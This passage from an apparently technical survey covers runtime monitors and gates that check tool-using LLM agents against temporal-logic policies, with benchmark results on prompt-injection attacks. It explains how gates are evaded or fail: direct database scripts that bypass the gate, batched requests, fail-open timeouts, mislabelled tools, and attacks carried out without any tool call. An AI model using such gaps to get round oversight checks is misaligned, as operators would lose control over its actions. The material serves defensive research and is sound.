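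The 52.4% probably overstates how well the monitor recognises an attack in progress. An attacked run also contains the user's legitimate task, and an early alarm may concern a payment or email that the user wanted. This is a particular problem in banking, one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Alarms on successful attacks | Alarms on benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
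| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |

The monitor catches nearly every banking attack because it raises an alarm on nearly every banking run. The agent's job involves moving money, which is also what the attacker wants it to do.

### Wrong labels

Some verdicts were wrong because the program mislabelled the tools. It searched tool names for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and found it in "slack". Calls such as `invite_user_to_slack` therefore counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in the same run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. The program also mistook tools that only look up past transactions for payment tools, which caused false alarms on benign runs.

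After these corrections, Kekatos and colleagues compared the program's labels for 54 tools with their own manual labels, and 47 matched exactly. When they repeated the AgentDojo replay with the manual labels, detection rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but alarms on benign runs also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%. They conclude that their main figures are not optimistic. That is true of detection, but the false alarm rate is optimistic because the program had not labelled some risky tools as risky. Better labels alone would therefore not make these policies usable.

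### Why rules about the past became rules about actions

The recordings contain almost no approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. If a trace never contains *approve*, the policy G(delete → O approve) gives the same verdicts as G ¬delete. The monitor then checks only the type of action, and a list of forbidden keywords would work just as well.

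In AgentDojo, approvals are missing because the user writes a single message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user can't respond to a proposed action. STAC chains have 2.61 user messages on average. A strict search of these messages found permission in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3.

To check whether agent recordings always lack approvals, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines and shops. Its rules require the agent to ask the user before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before such a change. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the policies would catch.

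None of the three attack collections records event times either, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test policies with time limits. One such policy allows the agent to export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for one at 48 hours. This test shows that the policy language can express such limits, but it does not measure how well they would detect attacks.

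### Policies that use earlier data

The recordings contain some useful history, such as earlier payees. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run, it pays an account that appears only in an email. Both runs call the same tools in the same order, so a monitor must compare the account numbers to distinguish them.

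Kekatos and colleagues wrote two policies of this kind. One raises an alarm about a payment only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. The other does the same for emails to people who have not appeared in the user's contacts, calendar or similar records. They compared each with the generic policy for the same type of action:

| Policy | Alarms on successful attacks | Alarms on benign runs |
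|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any message or export without approval (workspace) | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient (workspace) | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee policy removes almost half of the false alarms and misses relatively few additional attacks. But there were only 25 benign banking runs, so the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% amounts to five runs. Over recordings from many models, the policy removed alarms from 75 of 700 benign banking runs, and the email policy removed them from 37 of 1,376 workspace runs. Kekatos and colleagues report tiny p-values for these reductions. However, the size of each reduction is more informative than its p-value, because each new policy only adds a condition to an old one and so can remove alarms but never add any.

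The gain is also smaller when the monitor checks all five types of action. With both refinements, alarms on benign runs across the four groups of tasks fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because these runs still set off the other policies. Detection fell slightly, from 69.9% to 69.4%.

Attackers can falsify the recorded origin of data, so a trace must bind each such record to its actual source.

### What a trace should record

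Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields:

| Fields | What a monitor could check with them |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | whether an approval is still recent, or a deadline has passed |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | who did what, and by what means |
| `object`, `recipient` | which records the action affects, and who receives something |
| `approval_id` | which approval covers the action |
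| `session_id` | which session the event belongs to |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | where the data came from, and whether to trust it |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | what the action changed |

The attack collections record tools and actions, and some of their events identify an object or a recipient. They lack timestamps, approval and session identifiers, the two state fields, and trust domains. For the database agent, an approval identifier would distinguish an approval for task A from one for task B, if the approval record includes its scope. The state fields would show whether a script had copied records or deleted them. With timestamps, P4's deadline could be set in minutes instead of events.

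Kekatos and colleagues consider that recording these fields adds little overhead, because the software that executes a tool call has all of them at that moment. This is plausible for a timestamp or an identifier. Recording the state of a large database before and after every script would take much more storage, so a company might do this only for actions that are hard to undo.

Even if traces in a benchmark like AgentDojo had an approval field, it would stay empty because the user never gets to respond. A better test would combine conversations like those in τ-bench with labelled attacks like those in AgentDojo. It could then test the monitor on both approved and unapproved versions of the same risky action.

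## Allowing or blocking an action while the verdict is open

The monitors described so far report a verdict without intervening in the agent's actions. A gate holds each tool call before it takes effect, and the agent cannot continue until the gate allows or blocks the call. The gate therefore has to do one or the other even when the verdict is "?".

A gate evaluates the prefix that would exist if the pending event took place. Suppose the database agent has produced *other, open* and now requests a deletion. The gate for P1 (no deletion before an approval) evaluates *other, open, delete*. The verdict is "false", so the gate blocks the call. Because no records were deleted, the run is still *other, open* and P1 is still "?". If a person then approves, the agent may delete the records.

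### "Not a bad prefix" and "policy satisfied"

The usual rule is to block an event if it would make the policy false and to allow it otherwise. If an event is allowed, we know only that the new prefix isn't bad, and the agent's next request may still violate the policy.

Stricter rules sound safer, but they stop the agent from working. On the run *other, open, approve, delete, close, report*, three possible rules have these effects:

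| The gate allows an event only if the verdict would be | Blocked for P1 | Blocked for P2 (a report at some point) | Blocked for P3 (every credential closed eventually) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | *other, open* | everything before *report* | everything |
| true or presumably true | nothing | everything before *report* | *open* |
| anything except false | nothing | nothing | nothing |

P3 has no good prefixes, so a gate that allows actions only when the verdict is "true" blocks every action. A gate that also allows them when the verdict is "presumably true" would still block every *open*, so the agent could never get a credential, because each *open* makes P3 presumably false until the matching *close*.

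For a safety policy, the most permissive rule is enough, because the gate can stop the event that would complete the first bad prefix.

### When no verdict arrives

A computed "?" is different from a missing verdict. The monitor may crash, take too long or receive a script it cannot classify, and the engineer has to decide in advance whether the gate then allows the call (fail-open) or blocks it (fail-closed). In Ferrando's AgenticRV, each monitor has a deadline, and an answer that arrives after the decision cannot change it.

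The better choice depends on the action. When the gate has no verdict on a deletion, blocking it delays the work, but allowing it may lose the records. Blocking a *close* keeps the credential open, which is what P3 is meant to prevent. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) warn in *AgentLTL* that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state.

The two cases are easy to confuse when configuring a gate. AgenticRV translates every monitor's output into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error", and its failure rules apply to inconclusive results as well as to timeouts. An engineer might translate an LTL3 monitor's "?" as "inconclusive" because the names match. With a fail-closed rule, the gate for P3 would then block every call. For a safety policy, "?" should become "permit", and "inconclusive" should be kept for cases where the monitor lacks evidence about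 what the agent is doing.

### Why a gate cannot enforce P3

An agent violates P3 by leaving out an event, and a gate cannot add the missing event because it can only remove events from a run. The gate could refuse every *open*, which would satisfy P3 but prevent the agent from doing its job. It could also block everything except *close* while a credential is open, but then the agent could not use the credential.

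A deadline helps only partly. The gate for P4, which requires a *close* within three events, can allow two other calls after an *open* and then block everything except *close*. If the agent then does nothing, the trace never becomes a bad prefix for P4, and the credential stays open. The gate also cannot block events that the agent doesn't cause. If a person's approval is the third event, P4 fails even though the gate worked correctly, so the engineer should count only the agent's own calls. To ensure that the credential is closed, the software around the agent has to revoke it.

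Another option is to check the agent's plan before the agent starts. In CaMeL, an existing defence against malicious instructions hidden in data, a language model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates this program into a finite-state model. A model checker then determines whether every path through the model satisfies the policy. One example policy, which has the same form as P3, requires whoever opens an incident ticket to eventually close it. If a path violates the policy, the system describes that path to the language model and prompts it for a better plan.

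This works because the plan describes the possible continuations, and a monitor normally has no such description. The model allows each loop to continue or stop at any iteration, so the checker may reject some safe plans. CaMeL also keeps checking individual calls during execution, and if it stopped an approved plan between *open* and *close*, the ticket would stay open. Many agents choose each call only after reading the previous result, so they have no complete plan to check.

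### Attempts and effects

When a gate blocks a deletion, the agent has attempted it but no records have disappeared. Ferrando shows that a gate can go wrong if its monitor confuses the two. Suppose the database agent requests a deletion too early, then gets an approval and tries again:

| Event | P1, judged on attempts | Gate that follows this verdict | Gate that judges effects |
|---|---|---|---|
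| 1. the agent requests *delete* | false | blocks | blocks |
| 2. a person approves | false | | |
| 3. the agent requests *delete* | false | blocks | allows |
| 4. the agent requests *report* | false | blocks | allows |

The monitor of attempts correctly stays at "false", because the agent requested a deletion without approval and no later event can change that. But a gate that blocks whenever this monitor outputs "false" will block every later request, including harmless ones. A company may want this if one forbidden attempt is reason enough to abort the task.

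Otherwise it needs what Ferrando calls a recoverable gate, which checks each new request against the effects that have actually occurred. At the third event, the completed run contains only *approve*, so the gate allows the deletion.

Resetting the monitor after every rejection is an unsafe shortcut. If the agent had approval for a deletion and the gate then blocked another request, the reset would erase the approval and the gate would refuse the legitimate deletion. Worse, if a person had withdrawn the approval, the reset could erase the withdrawal.

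ContrAgent, the contract system of Xiao and colleagues, also removes a rejected call from the trace it monitors. The trace then looks the same whether an agent has tried fifty forbidden deletions or none. A second monitor that records attempts but doesn't control the gate would let an operator see the difference.

Ferrando tested recoverable gates on a scripted incident-response agent. One monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before the agent repaired anything, and it blocked reports labelled as secret. The other checked where each report was going and whether its text contained a secret key. Seven scripted runs contained 34 requests, six of them unsafe:

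| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| approvals, backups and labels | 2 | 0 |
| destination and text of reports | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The first monitor missed a report to a forbidden address and a secret report with the wrong label. The second missed a repair without approval and one whose approval was too old. After a rejection, the gate still allowed later safe requests. Ferrando wrote both the requests and the rules, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often it would stop a real agent from doing harm.

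The checks took little time, but the monitors did no real computation. A tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 milliseconds with eight.

### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every violation of a safety policy under four conditions. Let L be the set of finite runs that are not bad prefixes. The conditions are:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
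2. The gate handles one request at a time and checks it against the effects that have actually occurred.
3. The gate rejects every request that would take the run out of L, and it does so before the effect.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, really stops the call.

The proof is by induction on the number of effects in the run. The empty run is in L. Suppose the completed run u is in L and the agent requests x. If the gate blocks x, the run is still u. If x takes effect, the gate must have checked ux, and it would have blocked x if ux were outside L. So ux is in L, and the same argument applies to the next request.

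Each condition can fail in practice:

| Condition | A way it can fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs a script that connects to the database directly, so the gate never receives the deletion. |
| 2 | Each deletion needs its own approval. After one approval the agent requests two deletions at once, and the gate checks both against the same run and allows both. |
| 3 | The gate mistakes a harmless tool for an approval because of its name, and then allows an unapproved deletion. |
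| 4 | The monitor times out and the gate fails open. |

The third condition is also why a gate needs early verdicts. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ContrAgent, which rewrites formulas after each event, may detect a violation later than the first bad prefix. With such a delay, a gate would let through the action that makes the violation unavoidable, whereas a monitor would raise its alarm late.

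For example, ContrAgent checks each contract separately. If an engineer entered the two reporting rules (report eventually, but never after a deletion) as two contracts, the gate would allow a deletion before the first report. It would then have to block every report, so the agent could no longer satisfy the first rule. ContrAgent checks its contracts for conflicts in advance, but these two would pass because an agent can satisfy both by reporting first and deleting afterwards.

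The theorem guarantees nothing useful for P3. P3 has no bad prefixes, so L contains every finite run, and a gate that never blocks anything meets the third condition.

### Duties that are still pending

Systems for language-model agents differ most in how they handle a duty that the agent has not yet fulfilled.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which has its own policy language with operators such as Before and After. Agent-C translates policies into first-order logic, which can express, for example, that two calls concern the same order. A solver then checks whether the trace would still satisfy the policy if the proposed call were added. Unlike an ordinary gate, Agent-C intervenes while the language model is still generating the call. If the call would break the policy, Agent-C makes the model go back and generate another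 one, up to a limited number of attempts.

In this system, an agent complies if its trace satisfies the policy at every step. P3 would therefore fail as soon as *open* occurs, because a trace that ends there contains an unclosed credential. Kamath and colleagues claim their guarantee only for safety policies, and their two introductory examples concern earlier calls and the current state of an order. The system needs no special check at the end of a run, because a run that complies at every step also complies at the last one.

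AgentLTL uses a form of first-order LTL on finite traces. Before each call, it checks the trace so far with that call added, and blocks the call only if a rule has definitely failed. A rule such as "every opened file must eventually be closed" cannot definitely fail while the run continues, so AgentLTL checks it only when the run ends. An unclosed file then lowers the run's score, but it is too late to block any calls.

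ContrAgent uses contracts written in LTL for finite traces, with four verdicts like those of De Giacomo and colleagues. It blocks a call only if no continuation could satisfy the contract. It would therefore let the agent keep working with an open credential under a contract like P3. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent lists the open duties and prompts the agent to fulfil them. If the agent doesn't, the contract fails. If a contract requires a particular call immediately after some event, ContrAgent prompts the agent to make that call and blocks any other.

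Of these measures, only the reminder might lead the agent to close its credential, and the agent can ignore it. It also works only if the session has an end and the agent still gets a turn then.

According to *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), TemporalGuard treats a conversation with a language model as a trace and checks it against safety policies written in past-time LTL. These policies are conditions on the past, so they leave no duties pending, and an engineer could use this method for P1 but not for P3.

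| System | What it checks during the run | A pending duty during the run | An unfulfilled duty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | whether the trace so far satisfies the policy | outside the guarantee | outside the guarantee |
| AgentLTL | whether a rule has definitely failed | ignored for now | lowers the score |
| ContrAgent | whether any continuation can satisfy the contract | the agent may continue | a reminder, then failure |
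| TemporalGuard | whether the past meets the policy | cannot arise | cannot arise |

### How blocking affected the agents' work

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. Conformance measures how well an agent keeps to the rules for using its tools. Utility is the share of tasks that it completes while following the policy:

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Utility without | Utility with |
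|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Both models date from 2025. For models with openly available weights, average conformance rose from 37.8% to 100%. Two earlier guardrail systems reached 82.3% and 73.8%. Blocking didn't prevent these agents from finishing their tasks, but the definition of utility favours the gate because it excludes tasks that an unguarded agent completes by breaking a rule.

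Xiao and colleagues obtained a similar result on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven areas. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out:

| Setting | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
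| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second language model was as safe as ContrAgent, but it blocked so many actions that the agent completed only a quarter of the permitted tasks. With a weaker version of Gemini, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. On tasks with ten or more rules, success fell to 18% with the prompt alone but stayed at 77% or above with ContrAgent.

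AgentLTL's results are less favourable to blocking. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models tasks that required up to 50 calls in a prescribed order, and ran each model 360 times in each of three settings. In the baseline, nothing intervened. Under "block-and-warn", the gate stopped a forbidden call but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", repeated violations of the same rule ended the run. The score is the weighted share of rules that the finished run satisfied:

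| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The warnings helped five of the seven models. Ending the run was the worst setting for three of the seven by these figures, though Elkoussy and Perez write that it was four. It scored badly partly because a run that ends early also fails the rules about calls it never reached. A gate that returns an explanation and lets the agent try something else therefore seems better than one that ends the run, at least where the agent can still correct its mistake. The tools in this test only did arithmetic, so a wrong call caused no damage. If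 the tools could make real deletions, it would be hard to justify a gate that allows a call when the agent repeats it.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score as a reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its average score on the full set of tasks rose from 0.562 to 0.775. Unlike blocking, training can make an agent more likely to perform a required action, but it gives no guarantee for any particular run.

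### What 100% conformance covers

A gate that allows only calls satisfying a formula should score 100% when those calls are checked against the same formula. That score shows that the gate works as designed, but not whether the formula expresses what the company wants.

Agent-C's examples show how a formal condition can differ from the written rule it translates. One τ-bench rule requires the agent to identify a customer by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Kamath and colleagues' formula for looking up an order accepts only identification by email, so on its own it would block a customer who had correctly given a name and postcode. Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The corresponding condition accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation,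 but it does not check that the card exists.

An agent can also do harm without a tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks on 22 models through ContrAgent. The share of successful attacks fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and ContrAgent's contracts wrongly stopped 0.8% of legitimate tasks. In 82% of the attacks the contracts missed, the agent made no malicious call. For example, it might give the attacker's answer in its own text. The contracts also used each task's reference solution to determine which recipients were legitimate, and a company would not have a list of legitimate recipients for new tasks. Contracts derived from the attacks themselves lowered the share of successful attacks to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on the same attacks.

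The choice of rules can matter more than the monitor. On the R-Judge records, generic rules about approvals caught only 23.6% of the unsafe cases in the replay study. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts based on R-Judge's own list of risks. These contracts caught 87.0%, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct.

A monitor can check the 37 rules written for τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. The set leaves out rules that depend on facts in the database, so an agent could satisfy all 37 and still break the company's written policy.

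### A decision with numbers

Suppose the database agent asks for a credential. The verdict on P3 is "?" before the request and stays "?" whether the gate allows or refuses it. If the agent gets the credential and never closes it, the company loses 100 units, say because someone else finds and uses it. If the gate refuses a credential that the agent would have closed, the company loses 1 unit from the delay.

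Let p be the probability that the agent never closes the credential. The expected loss is 100p for allowing the request and 1 − p for blocking it. Blocking has the lower expected loss when 100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101, or about 1%.

| Agent | p | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.998 | allow |
| careless | 5% | 5.00 | 0.95 | block |

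LTL3 and RV-LTL give both agents the same verdicts, so the gate needs another source for p, such as past runs or a learned model like ProbGuard.

It takes a lot of data to determine whether p is above or below 1%. If an agent has closed its credential in each of 30 independent runs, p could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a value of 1% or more would take 299 such runs without a failure.

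When p is uncertain, the gate can also hold the request and ask a person, an option in both AgenticRV and ContrAgent. Suppose asking incurs a loss of 0.3 units and the person always decides correctly. Asking then has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 0.3% and 70%. For the careless agent, it reduces the expected loss from 0.95 to 0.3.

The same calculation can justify blocking on a weak alarm. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the alarm rates from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* would mean that only about 2.4% of alarms were genuine. Blocking would still have a lower expected loss than allowing if a missed attack counted as a loss of 100 and a needless block as a loss of 1. If a needless block counted as 5 instead, blocking would be justified only when more than about 4.8% of alarms were genuine, so the gate should let the call through.
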